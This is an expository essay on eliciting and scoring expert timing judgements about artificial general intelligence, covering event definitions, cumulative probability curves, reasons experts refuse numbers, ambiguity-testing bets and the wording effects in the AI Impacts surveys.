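# Numerical and qualitative timing judgements from experts who distrust probabilities

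## What a timing judgement contains

A timing judgement is a statement about when an event will happen, or whether it will happen by a given date. Doctors make such judgements about how long a patient will live, intelligence analysts about wars and elections, and computer scientists about machines that could do all human work. Forecasters turn to experts when data are missing or sparse, and they usually want probabilities, which are easy to average and score. Some experts refuse to give them, often because they think a number would imply knowledge that nobody has. These experts will still say something about timing, and the forecaster has to work out how useful it is.

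"Not for decades" is a typical answer of this sort. Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research group, gave a similar one in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he told an interviewer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is "many decades away". A forecaster who writes down only "decades" has no agreed event, no date, and no indication of how confident Ng is.

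### Which event

The event is whatever has to happen for the judgement to come true, and people who talk about AGI often have different events in mind. In March 2026, a few weeks after Ng's interview, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had already arrived. His timing and Ng's are decades apart, but both could be right because they were using different definitions. Huang was replying to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as a system that can start, grow and run a successful technology company worth billions of dollars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Ng meant an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, from learning to drive a truck to writing a PhD thesis. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, points out that no definition of AGI is universally accepted, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming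 “AGI” is imminent*, that the meaning has shifted since only technical papers used the term.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, remarked in 2016 that forecasters of human-level AI rarely specify which capability they mean, and it sketched two possibilities. Somebody worried about jobs could ask when machines will replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after 12 months of training and at the same cost as a human. Somebody worried about losing control of AI could pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine will match a 90th-percentile worker after one month of training, at any cost. The two dates could fall in different decades.

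Even carefully worded questions can still produce inconsistent dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They collected 1,714 answers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also collected 774 answers about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined answers reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of full automation in 2116.

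Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that respondents reached the automation question after several questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Either difference could have affected the answers. A forecaster who quotes "2047" or "2116" without the exact question leaves out context that could change the date by up to 69 years.

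Those answers are now three years old, and much of the recent argument is about other events again. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a superhuman AI researcher will probably appear in 2027 unless the leading developers deliberately slow down, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. An AI that outdoes human AI researchers is narrower than a machine that does every task. The forecast is also conditional, so it has not failed if the developers slow down and no such AI appears in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through that month's revised estimates and heads one section "Time Until What?", which seems the right question to ask.

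### Which date, and how likely

The deadline is the date by which the event must have happened. "Decades" gives a deadline only to a listener who knows whether it is meant as a minimum or a maximum. Ng used it as a minimum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as a maximum in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, where he found it credible that human-level AI could come "within a small number of decades". Journalists also use "as soon as", which marks the early end of somebody's range. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. That sentence holds whether the speaker puts the chance at 2% or at 60%.

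Even an expert who offers dates freely may leave out the likelihood. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI was 5 to 10 years away, and in the spring that it might come in "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus set the two statements side by side in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis had moved to 2028 or 2029. He did not say how surprised he would be if AGI missed the window around 2030, so a forecaster cannot get the chance of AGI by 2029 from any of these remarks. Tom's Guide adds that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, which is another reason not to read his dates as a plain report of what he believes.

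A timing judgement can state an event, a deadline and a likelihood in one sentence. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, said in TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years* that the chance of human-level AI within 30 years was better than fifty-fifty. "Human-level" could be defined more precisely, and the 30 years run from the day he spoke, so anyone who quotes him also has to give the date of the interview.

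### A curve, and one point on it

Together, those give a cumulative probability, which is the probability that the event has happened by a given date. If T is the date of the event, the expert's full judgement is F(t) = P(T ≤ t) for every date t. Here are an invented expert's probabilities for three dates.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
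| 2045 | 50% | 40% |
| 2070 | 80% | 30% |
| Later, or never | – | 20% |

An event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2045, so the figures in the middle column can't fall as the dates get later. The rows can be joined into a curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) did this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They took three points from each machine-learning researcher in a 2016 survey, fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45. They got the points either by naming years and asking for probabilities (fixed-year questions) or by naming probabilities and asking for years (fixed-probability questions).

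If asked "when?", the invented expert will probably answer 2045, which is one point on the curve. A listener who hears only "2045" might reasonably shelve any plans for 2030, although the expert thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of needing them. A colleague who holds 10% by 2042 and 90% by 2048 would give the same date but mean something very different. The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) makes the same point with two graphs in *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014). Each shows an expert whose best estimate of some proportion is 50%, but one is confident that the true figure is near that and the other thinks almost any figure is about as likely. Dstl warns that important decisions may rest on estimates that the experts themselves are very unsure of.

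Real curves can also be lopsided. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts on AI and related fields. He asked them by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty answered in full. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists their median answers as 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 50% year is ten years after the 10% year, but the 90% year is another thirty-five years later, a difference that can't be seen from the 2035 figure alone.

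The curve is still useful after a date has passed. Suppose 2045 passes and the event has not happened. The invented expert had given a 50% chance to it not happening by 2045, including 30 percentage points for the years 2046 to 2070. If nothing else has changed the expert's mind, the chance that it happens by 2070 is now 30/50, or 60%. Someone who had recorded only "2045" would have to ask the expert again.

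The last 20% may mean that the event will come after 2070 or that it will never come, and the table doesn't show which. Experts do distinguish the two. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, when we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (details are in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*). Eighty fellows replied, and Etzioni reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that 92.5% of them placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. That figure includes the roughly 25% who, according to BioEdge, thought it would never happen. The rest of that group, roughly two-thirds of all respondents, expected it eventually, including one who said, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

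The difference between "later" and "never" matters for forecasts beyond the next few decades, even if both camps agree until then. If the event has not happened by New Year's Day 2071, an expert whose 20% all means "later" should still be certain that it is coming, while an expert whose 20% all means "never" should no longer expect it. With any weight at all on "never", the event has no finite average date, and an expert who thinks "never" more likely than not cannot name a year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Fitted curves can hide this. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, whose cumulative probability always climbs towards 100%. The fitted curve therefore represents a respondent who suspects that HLMI is impossible as someone who expects it very late.

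### Ways of answering

Few experts will draw the curve unprompted. Forecasters have tried many ways of getting at some part of it:

- Asked for a probability, the expert says how likely the event is by a named date.
- Asked for a date, the expert names a year, with or without a likelihood attached.
- A range is two dates or two probabilities given in place of one.
- In a comparison the expert says which of two things is likelier, or which of two bets looks better, and the forecaster works back from the choices.
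- A word such as "unlikely" or "probable" stands in for the number.
- A yes-or-no answer says whether the expert expects the event, or would be surprised by it, within a stated period.
- With scenarios, the expert picks the described future that the world will most resemble by some date.
- In an interview the expert talks, and the forecaster looks for events, deadlines and likelihoods in the transcript afterwards.

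Qualitative formats, which never require the expert to state a numerical probability, include words, yes-or-no answers, scenarios, interviews, and comparisons used only to put events in order. In practice the formats overlap. In 2019 the computer scientist Ernie Davis said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* that he would be surprised if AI reached human levels across the board within 50 years. This gives a usable event, a deadline of 2069 and a likelihood expressed as surprise. He also put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of our major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred. That number is easy to pair with the wrong event, and it is almost no help in estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

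### Scoring an answer

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things she calls 10% likely will happen. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated. The base rate is how often an event happens in comparable cases. If 3 of 10 similar projects finished on time, the base rate is 30%. Someone who always answers with the base rate may be very well calibrated but can't help tell which projects are more likely to finish on time. There is no obvious set of comparable cases for a machine that outperforms everybody at everything, so choosing one requires judgement.

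The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. Take ten forecasts of 10%, where one of the ten events happens:

(9 × (0.1 − 0)² + 1 × (0.1 − 1)²) ÷ 10 = (0.09 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

Answering "no" to all ten, scored as 0%, would get 0.10, and a cautious 50% each time would get 0.25. So the forecaster does best by saying 10% when that is what she thinks, though only slightly better than by answering "no".

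How soon a timing judgement can be fully scored depends on whether and when the event happens. If the invented expert's event came in 2028, all three rows of the table would be settled at once, with squared errors of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. If it never came, the last row would stay open until the end of 2070.

### When an answer is usable

An expert's answer is usable if a forecaster can compare it with other experts' answers, it can turn out wrong, and it could change a decision.

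Two timing judgements can be compared only if they share an event and a deadline, and Ng's and Huang's do not. For a judgement to be able to turn out wrong, it needs a deadline above all. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote that we will not see AGI this decade, using the definition Hassabis had given in January, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. That claim has a nearly fixed deadline, since "this decade" ends in December 2029 or December 2030 depending on how decades are counted. Hassabis has named years on both sides of that line, so the difference could decide who was right. Ng's "many decades" would be wrong if AGI arrived in 2030, but it could remain right for a very long time if AGI does not arrive. No single outcome refutes a stated probability such as 10%, which can be shown to be wrong only by a bad score over many forecasts.

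Whether an answer could change a decision depends on the decision. Imagine a ministry that would prepare for AGI arriving by 2030 if the chance were 10%, but not if it were 1%. An expert who says "decades away" could hold either view, so the answer is too vague for the ministry to use. Dstl suggests asking how many times out of ten the event would happen. This is sensible, but the answer is still a probability, and some experts will notice. When Pei Wang, one of Kruel's interviewees, was asked about the risk of human extinction from AI, he said it made little sense to talk about "probability" there at all. He would presumably feel the same about times out of ten.

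None of the tests strictly requires a number. Suppose a forecaster writes out a definition of AGI and asks an expert whether it will exist by the end of 2030, and the expert says no. Other experts can answer the same question, the answer can be checked when 2030 ends, and the ministry might act on it if it trusts the expert's flat denials. "A 37% chance of AGI eventually" contains a number but fails the first two tests.

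## Finding out why an expert refuses a number

One expert won't put a probability on AGI by 2035 because she has no data, while another has a figure in mind but doesn't want it recorded. Their refusals look identical in a transcript, but a promise of anonymity might persuade the second expert to give a figure and wouldn't address the first expert's objection. A forecaster should therefore find out why an expert refuses before choosing another way to ask.

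Alan Barnes, who directed a division of Canadian government intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa, observed that Canadian analysts disliked expressing uncertainty in numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, lists the reasons Barnes found. Analysts thought it hard to calculate a figure for something knowable in theory but unknown to them. They worried that a number would mislead readers by looking more precise than it was. They also feared that somebody would use the numbers to evaluate them, since numbers are easy to test with a Brier score. Dhami adds from wider research that people find words easier and more natural than numbers.

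Pei Wang's objection to talk of "probability" also belongs on the list. He objects to the question itself, so better data wouldn't resolve his objection.

An expert can hold several of these views at once, and the one she mentions may not be the one that makes her refuse a number. Few people will volunteer, for example, that they don't want to be scored.

### Nothing to calculate from

Arnell, Tompkins and Adger (2005), in *Eliciting information from experts on the likelihood of rapid climate change*, asked key scientists with expertise in abrupt climate change for the likelihood of two events. These were a collapse of the thermohaline circulation (the ocean currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic) and a rise in positive feedbacks (where warming causes further warming). A high proportion refused, and many preferred to rely on the output of future climate model simulations.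 Most of those who did answer gave low likelihoods, but for each event one scientist's figure was about ten times higher than the others.

A scientist can reasonably wait for better simulations, but this is awkward for a government that has to plan now. Because she expects a better answer later, she isn't quite claiming to know nothing, and the forecaster can ask which simulation she is waiting for, when it should be ready, and what result would worry her.

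Refusals also make the remaining numbers harder to interpret. Suppose nine scientists say 1% and a tenth says 10%. The average is 1.9%, almost double what nine of the ten believe. If another ten refused to give a number, nobody knows whether their estimates would have been closer to 1% or 10%.

In *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) held detailed interviews with 12 other leading climate scientists about much the same currents. This is weak evidence that interviews overcome refusals, because all 12 were willing to take part and we can't tell from them how many others would have said no. Experts who do answer such questions can also disagree widely. Ocean Motion's *Global Warming and Atlantic Currents Impact* describes a survey by Zickfeld and Levermann, unpublished at the time, in which some scientists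 saw no chance that the current would break down. Others put the chance of a complete shutdown above 50% if the world warmed by 4 to 5°C by 2100. A scientist who had refused to answer could fairly cite that spread as her reason. A minister might still want to know the spread, because hearing only from the scientists who saw no chance would be worse.

A simple check is to ask the same expert about something with a track record. An AI researcher who won't give a probability for AGI may readily give one for her group's next paper getting into a conference. If so, she doesn't object to probabilities in general, and her difficulty is the lack of evidence about AGI.

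### False precision

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began putting percentages into some of its reports. Samuel Wilson, who became its director that May, thought that if the weatherman could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too. But several analysts in the trial warned that percentages could suggest to some readers more precision than either the data or an analyst's "hunch" about the future could justify, as Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* (2014).

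The DIA had also added a letter, A, B or C, to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. They had little enthusiasm for the letters, but a majority favoured the percentages, which they believed increased their confidence in the information. The agency dropped the letters and extended the use of percentages. But this increased confidence was more or less what the analysts had feared, since readers would also place more trust in a percentage that came from a hunch.

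Forecasts without numbers can also sound certain. Dhami describes a count of words in American National Intelligence Estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Of the words listed, the most common was "will", which readers can take to mean near certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser analysed 379 declassified estimates written between 1964 and 1994 and found numerical expressions of uncertainty in only 4%. Another 18% didn't assess how uncertain the forecast outcome was.

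An expert who fears false precision is usually objecting to exact figures like "37%", and may not mind "about one in three" or "somewhere between 20% and 50%". The forecaster should accept the rougher answer, record the basis for it, and avoid making it more precise later. An expert who reluctantly said "about 30%" could reasonably be annoyed if a report averaged it with other estimates and gave the result as 31.4%.

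### Being held to the figure

Barnes got numbers from his own analysts by keeping the numbers out of their reports. His division had a fixed set of terms, each with a number attached. When an analyst wrote "very unlikely", the division recorded 1/10, but readers saw only the words. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist who worked with Barnes, described the system in the Canadian magazine Policy Options in 2014.

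The two men compared just over 1,500 forecasts, made over roughly six years, with what had happened. They set aside a few 50-50 forecasts. Of the rest, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the probabilities were very well calibrated. So analysts in Canadian intelligence had numbers worth stating, despite the reluctance there to state them.

Accountability still seems to have affected the answers. The small errors in calibration were mostly underconfidence, meaning that the analysts' probabilities were closer to 50% than their record justified. The analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered most to policy-makers, which Mandel attributes to the pressure to get such calls right. If his interpretation is right, a nervous expert who agrees to answer may still give a figure too close to 50%.

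The Canadian system deals with false precision better than with fear of evaluation. Readers never saw the numbers, so they couldn't take them too literally, but Barnes kept them partly to check them. An outside expert on AI can have more protection, because a forecaster can publish her figure without naming her. It also helps to agree in advance to score her over many forecasts rather than on one outcome.

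### A preference for words

Some experts have no principled objection to numbers but prefer to write "unlikely". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite three studies, published between 1988 and 1993, in which people on average preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. An expert asked for a forecast is giving a probability, but the same person would probably prefer a percentage when asking a surgeon about her own chances.

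This preference for words is common even among people who work with numbers. Mandel and Irwin mention accountants and a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. They give several explanations: words take less effort, some senders doubt that their audience can handle numbers, and others may want their judgements to be harder to check. The last of these is the fear of scoring again, and an expert with that fear would say "unlikely" just as the others would.

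Evidence from working intelligence agencies on whether readers want numbers is mixed. The DIA's favourable survey had a 17% response rate, and people who liked percentages may have been more likely to reply. Marchio also describes a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence. It found little concern about the usual "probably" and "likely", and nobody mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as something to copy.

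If an expert avoids numbers only because she finds words easier, she should not be hard to persuade. A 1975 CIA handbook reported that analysts who were used to words were fairly easy to move to numbers, though it was written to promote numerical methods. The forecaster can let the expert answer in her own words and then ask what number she had in mind. If she objects to giving a number even then, she probably has another reason.

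### The case against probabilities for AI

The fullest argument for refusal in AI concerns catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity or its future. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk it may be too late to act. But governments have to set priorities, and they don't worry much about alien invasions. The argument runs roughly like this:

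1. There are three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or rely on the judgement of people who have shown that they judge well.
2. Counting requires a reference class, which is a set of comparable cases. Car insurers have millions of drivers. Nobody has a collection of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI.
3. Theory can sometimes replace counting, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid that has never hit anything. No accepted theory tells us how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
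4. Judgement earns trust through scores on similar questions. Where events are unique, very rare or far away, forecasters can't build up such a record, and nobody can tell a good estimate from a bad one.
5. The probabilities are therefore guesses with a percentage sign, and governments should not base policy on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this position in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of that essay, reports that they contrast AI risk estimates with the actuarial data used to set insurance prices. They want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself, fund research that reduces uncertainty, monitor risks, and favour measures that help however AI develops.

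Their argument is about the probability of a catastrophe, and it is weaker against the probability of a date. The second and third steps still hold fairly well, since the choice of comparable technologies for AGI is disputed and no accepted theory gives its arrival year. The fourth is somewhat weaker. If the question is clearly defined, people will be able to settle "AGI by 2035" when 2035 ends, and they can score the same forecasters on nearer milestones in the meantime. It is uncertain whether skill on those milestones carries over to AGI, but the scores at least give people something to examine. The objection is also about public policy, so a researcher who cites it to avoid giving a date to a colleague planning a five-year project is applying it too broadly.

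There is a more general reply, which is that anybody who acts on a date has already taken a rough view of the probability. Take the ministry that would prepare for AGI by 2030 if the chance were 10%. Suppose preparing costs £1 million, and being caught unprepared would cost £10 million. Preparation is worth the money on average if

p × £10 million > £1 million, so p > 10%.

If the ministry's adviser says "we can't know the probability, so don't prepare", she is treating p as less than 10%, whether or not she would say so. A doctoral researcher commenting on a post by Marcus similarly wrote that people care about the probability of AI catastrophe because a higher figure would make them accept larger sacrifices to reduce the risk, so he would start by working out the thresholds at which decisions change. The same approach works for dates. An expert who can't choose between 4% and 7% may be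 willing to say "below one in ten", which is precise enough for the ministry's decision.

This reply yields a bound, which is much less informative than an estimate. It also works only if the ministry wants the lowest average cost. A ministry that prepares for the worst case, however unlikely it is, has no threshold, so nobody can infer a probability from its actions.

Refusing to give a number doesn't make doing nothing the safe choice. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the 2024 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, agreed that forecasts are unreliable and that there are no really good reference classes. He asked how anyone could then be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. He was happy for governments to choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. For timing, that means favouring measures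 that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070. There may not be enough of those measures to fill a budget, in which case someone has to decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI in 2030.

People who distrust probabilities still make timing judgements. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the Knight essay, first attacks the essay's claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. That is a qualitative timing judgement from two of the best-known critics of AI probabilities, and a forecaster who excluded them for refusing to give percentages would miss it.

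### Testing whether any probability fits

An objection like Pei Wang's can mean two things. Some people use "probability" only for how often something happens in a long run of cases. On that view, a coin has a probability of landing heads, but the arrival of AGI has no probability because it happens at most once. The forecaster can reply that she is asking how strongly the expert believes something. Ramsey, de Finetti and later Savage defined strength of belief precisely through choices between bets. Forecasters can also use such choices to reach a number.

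The expert may instead mean that her belief is too vague for any single number. The forecaster can test this with bets rather than argue about it.

Imagine an urn with 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. An expert can choose between $100 if a ball drawn from it is red and $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. She prefers the urn. She can then choose between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if AGI does *not* arrive by then, and she prefers the urn again. If p is her probability of AGI by the end of 2035, her first choice implies p < 0.5. Her second implies 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5. These can't both be true, so no single probability describes her belief.

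The choices make sense if she has only a rough idea of p. Suppose she thinks p is between 30% and 60%, and she judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That lowest chance is 30% for the bet on AGI by 2035, 40% for the bet against it, and 50% for the urn. She is avoiding ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

The mix of balls in the urn has to suit the expert's rough estimate. If she thinks the probability p of AGI by 2035 is somewhere between 60% and 80%, she would rather bet on AGI by 2035 than on red from a half-red urn, and the test would miss the ambiguity. An urn with 70 red balls and 30 blue would detect it. She would rather bet on red than on AGI by 2035, which implies p < 0.7, and would rather bet on blue than against AGI by 2035, which implies p > 0.7.

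She might also prefer the urn for practical reasons. If the urn pays today and the AGI bets pay in 2035, most people would take the urn both times, so all the bets should pay on the same day. She may also doubt that people will agree on whether AGI has arrived, which makes both AGI bets less attractive. That would be a sensible worry after the exchange between Huang and Fridman, so the forecaster needs to write down a definition and name a judge before starting.

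In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) ran a version of this test on 29 climate scientists. They asked about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Before the bets, each scientist gave three values in the usual way, which she thought the true figure had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

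For the 50% value, a scientist chose between betting on red and betting on blue in an urn that was half red and half blue, and then between betting that climate sensitivity was above her own middle value and betting that it was below. If she was indifferent both times, she chose between an urn bet and one of the climate bets. A firm preference in this third choice broke the axioms that choices must follow if probabilities are to describe them. Someone who is indifferent between the two climate bets but prefers the urn to one of them should also prefer it to the other, which leads to the same contradiction as above. Millner and colleagues built more complicated bets for the 5% and 95% values. They also gave everyone Daniel Ellsberg's classic problem, which has one urn of five red and five blue balls and another of ten balls in an unknown mix. Many people don't care which colour they bet on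 in either urn, but still prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know.

Five of the 29 scientists (17%) broke the rules on at least one climate bet, and nine (31%) broke them on Ellsberg's urns. To see whether ambiguity was the cause, Millner and colleagues compared the two results. Three of the nine who avoided the unknown urn also broke the rules on climate, compared with two of the other 20. If there were no connection, a gap at least that large in the same direction would turn up about 8% of the time (P = 0.083). This suggests a link, but the evidence depends on three people. The link was stronger at the 95% value alone (P = 0.045), where Millner and colleagues had reason to expect more ambiguity because past temperature records constrain very high sensitivities less.

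There was no sign that scientists with wider ranges broke the rules more often (P = 0.574), but with only five rule-breakers the experiment could easily have missed a connection. The distinction between giving a wide range and being unsure of one's probabilities is still sound. An expert may spread her probability over 60 years and be quite definite about each point on the curve, while another may give a narrow range and be unwilling to bet on it.

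The 24 scientists who passed matter as much to a forecaster as the five who failed, because single probabilities described their beliefs adequately at the values tested. Millner and colleagues think their experiment probably understates ambiguity, since climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in the field. All 29 had also agreed to give numbers, and experts who refuse may well be different. The arrival of AGI is much less settled, so more AI experts might fail, but that is no reason to assume a particular one would.

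Some people would still ask for one number from an expert who fails the test. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* describes the strict Bayesian view that the axioms define rational choice and anyone who breaks them is making a mistake. The usual reply is that people often keep their choices in Ellsberg's problem after someone explains the violation, but often change them in the Allais paradox, another puzzle about gambles. Their persistence doesn't prove them right, but it does suggest that a forecaster who insists on a single figure will get one that the expert doesn't believe. Millner and colleagues would run the test first and ask for imprecise probabilities only from experts who fail it. They add that ambiguity is not ignorance and doesn't excuse inaction.

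### Choosing a response

| Reason for refusing | Response |
|---|---|
| No data or model | Ask what evidence she is waiting for, and for a number on a nearer event that has a record |
| False precision | Accept a round figure or a probability range, and record what it rests on |
| Being held to the figure | Publish it without her name, and agree to score many forecasts together |
| Greater ease with words | Take the words first, then ask what number she meant |
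| A one-off event has no probability | Ask about strength of belief. If she still objects, use a qualitative format with a defined event and a deadline |
| Her belief fits no single number | Run the two-bet test. If she fails it, ask for a probability range |
| Numbers shouldn't drive policy | Ask only whether the chance is above or below the level at which the decision changes |

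## Asking directly for dates and probabilities

Some experts are comfortable giving numbers, and others become so once they know that a round figure will do or that nobody will publish their names. A forecaster can ask these people how likely the event is by some date. Their answers are easy to compare and score, so they are the standard for judging words, yes-or-no answers and scenarios. But they are sensitive to wording. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with experiments on wording built into the questionnaires, and changes that should have made little or no difference moved the typical answer by decades.

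### Two ways to ask

Forecasters can ask experts for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, or for the year by which HLMI reaches a fixed probability. Both questions are meant to measure the same curve of probability over time, so an expert who puts a 50% chance on HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%.

Someone who thinks HLMI will never come can answer 0% to any fixed-year question, but can't name a year by which the chance reaches 50%. Perhaps for that reason, some respondents enter enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data, reports that the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years and the median was 50. A fixed-year question also lets the forecaster who asks it choose the deadline, so she knows when she will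 be able to score the answer, but the years she chooses may hint at what counts as a sensible reply.

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned half its respondents to fixed-year questions and half to fixed-probability questions, and kept each person on one kind throughout. For HLMI, the fixed-year group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The fixed-probability group gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent therefore supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

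### From three answers to a curve

Three pairs of years and probabilities don't show what the expert thinks about the years in between. The two halves of the survey also can't be compared directly, since one half gave probabilities for round numbers of years and the other gave years for round probabilities. AI Impacts deals with both problems by fitting a curve to each person's three pairs.

Take an invented respondent who gave the median answer to each fixed-probability question about HLMI in 2023: 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. The gamma distribution spreads her probability over future years t according to

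f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The two adjustable numbers are k, which sets the shape of the curve, and θ, which stretches it along the time axis. Her cumulative probability F(t) is the area under f between now and year t. A computer then looks for the k and θ that make

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

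as small as possible. For this respondent the best values are roughly k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years.

| Years after the survey | Her answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 10 | – | 24% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.3% |
| 40 | – | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% |

The curve passes close to all three of her answers and adds figures for 10 and 40 years, which she never gave. AI Impacts gets the group's forecast by taking the mean of everyone's F(t) at each year. The published date is the year when this average curve crosses 50%, which may be a year that no respondent named.

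The curves fit other respondents' answers less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general match three points. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the fixed-probability answers. One person had put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He blames the use of squared errors, which gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight near 50% as near 99%, although the gap near 99% is a much bigger difference in belief.

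When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed. The gamma fit therefore doesn't explain the large effects of wording, but it represents one person's views poorly. The respondents only typed in numbers and never saw the curves. A forecaster working with a single expert can draw the curve, show it to her and ask whether it matches what she thinks. An expert who already worries about false precision will probably want to see the curve fitted to her three round numbers.

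### The year or the probability

In the 2016 survey, researchers asked to name a year gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. Those asked for the probability by a fixed year gave a median 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years. *Some survey results!* (Grace 2017), an early summary of those answers, reports that fixed-year questions also produced later forecasts for most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey. The same happened in most of the earlier tests on members of the public recruited online, so the effect isn't peculiar to people who build AI.

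Grace and colleagues report that fixed-year questions again produced later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the curve for the half of respondents asked fixed-probability questions reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the curve for the half asked fixed-year questions reached it after 34.

The gap also appears in the raw 2023 answers, without any curve-fitting. Researchers asked when the chance would be 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years gave medians of 10%, 30% and 50%, whereas the invented respondent's curve gives 24%, 50% and 82%.

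The problem also arises with questions about single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-year respondent put a 50% chance on full automation by 2043. Someone in the fixed-probability half who made the same forecast, naming 2043 as the 50% year, would have given a later date than about 85% of that group.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two halves should have held much the same views before reading them. The reason the wording matters so much is less clear. Asking when the chance will reach 50%, and then 90%, might lead people to assume that the event will happen. Asking about the next 10 years might remind them of everything that has to be finished by then. Both explanations are guesses, and neither helps a forecaster decide which set of answers to believe.

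### Tasks or occupations

There is a bigger gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour, two nearly identical events whose 50% dates were 69 years apart in 2023. The gap also appeared in 2016 and remains in the newest survey.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
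| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

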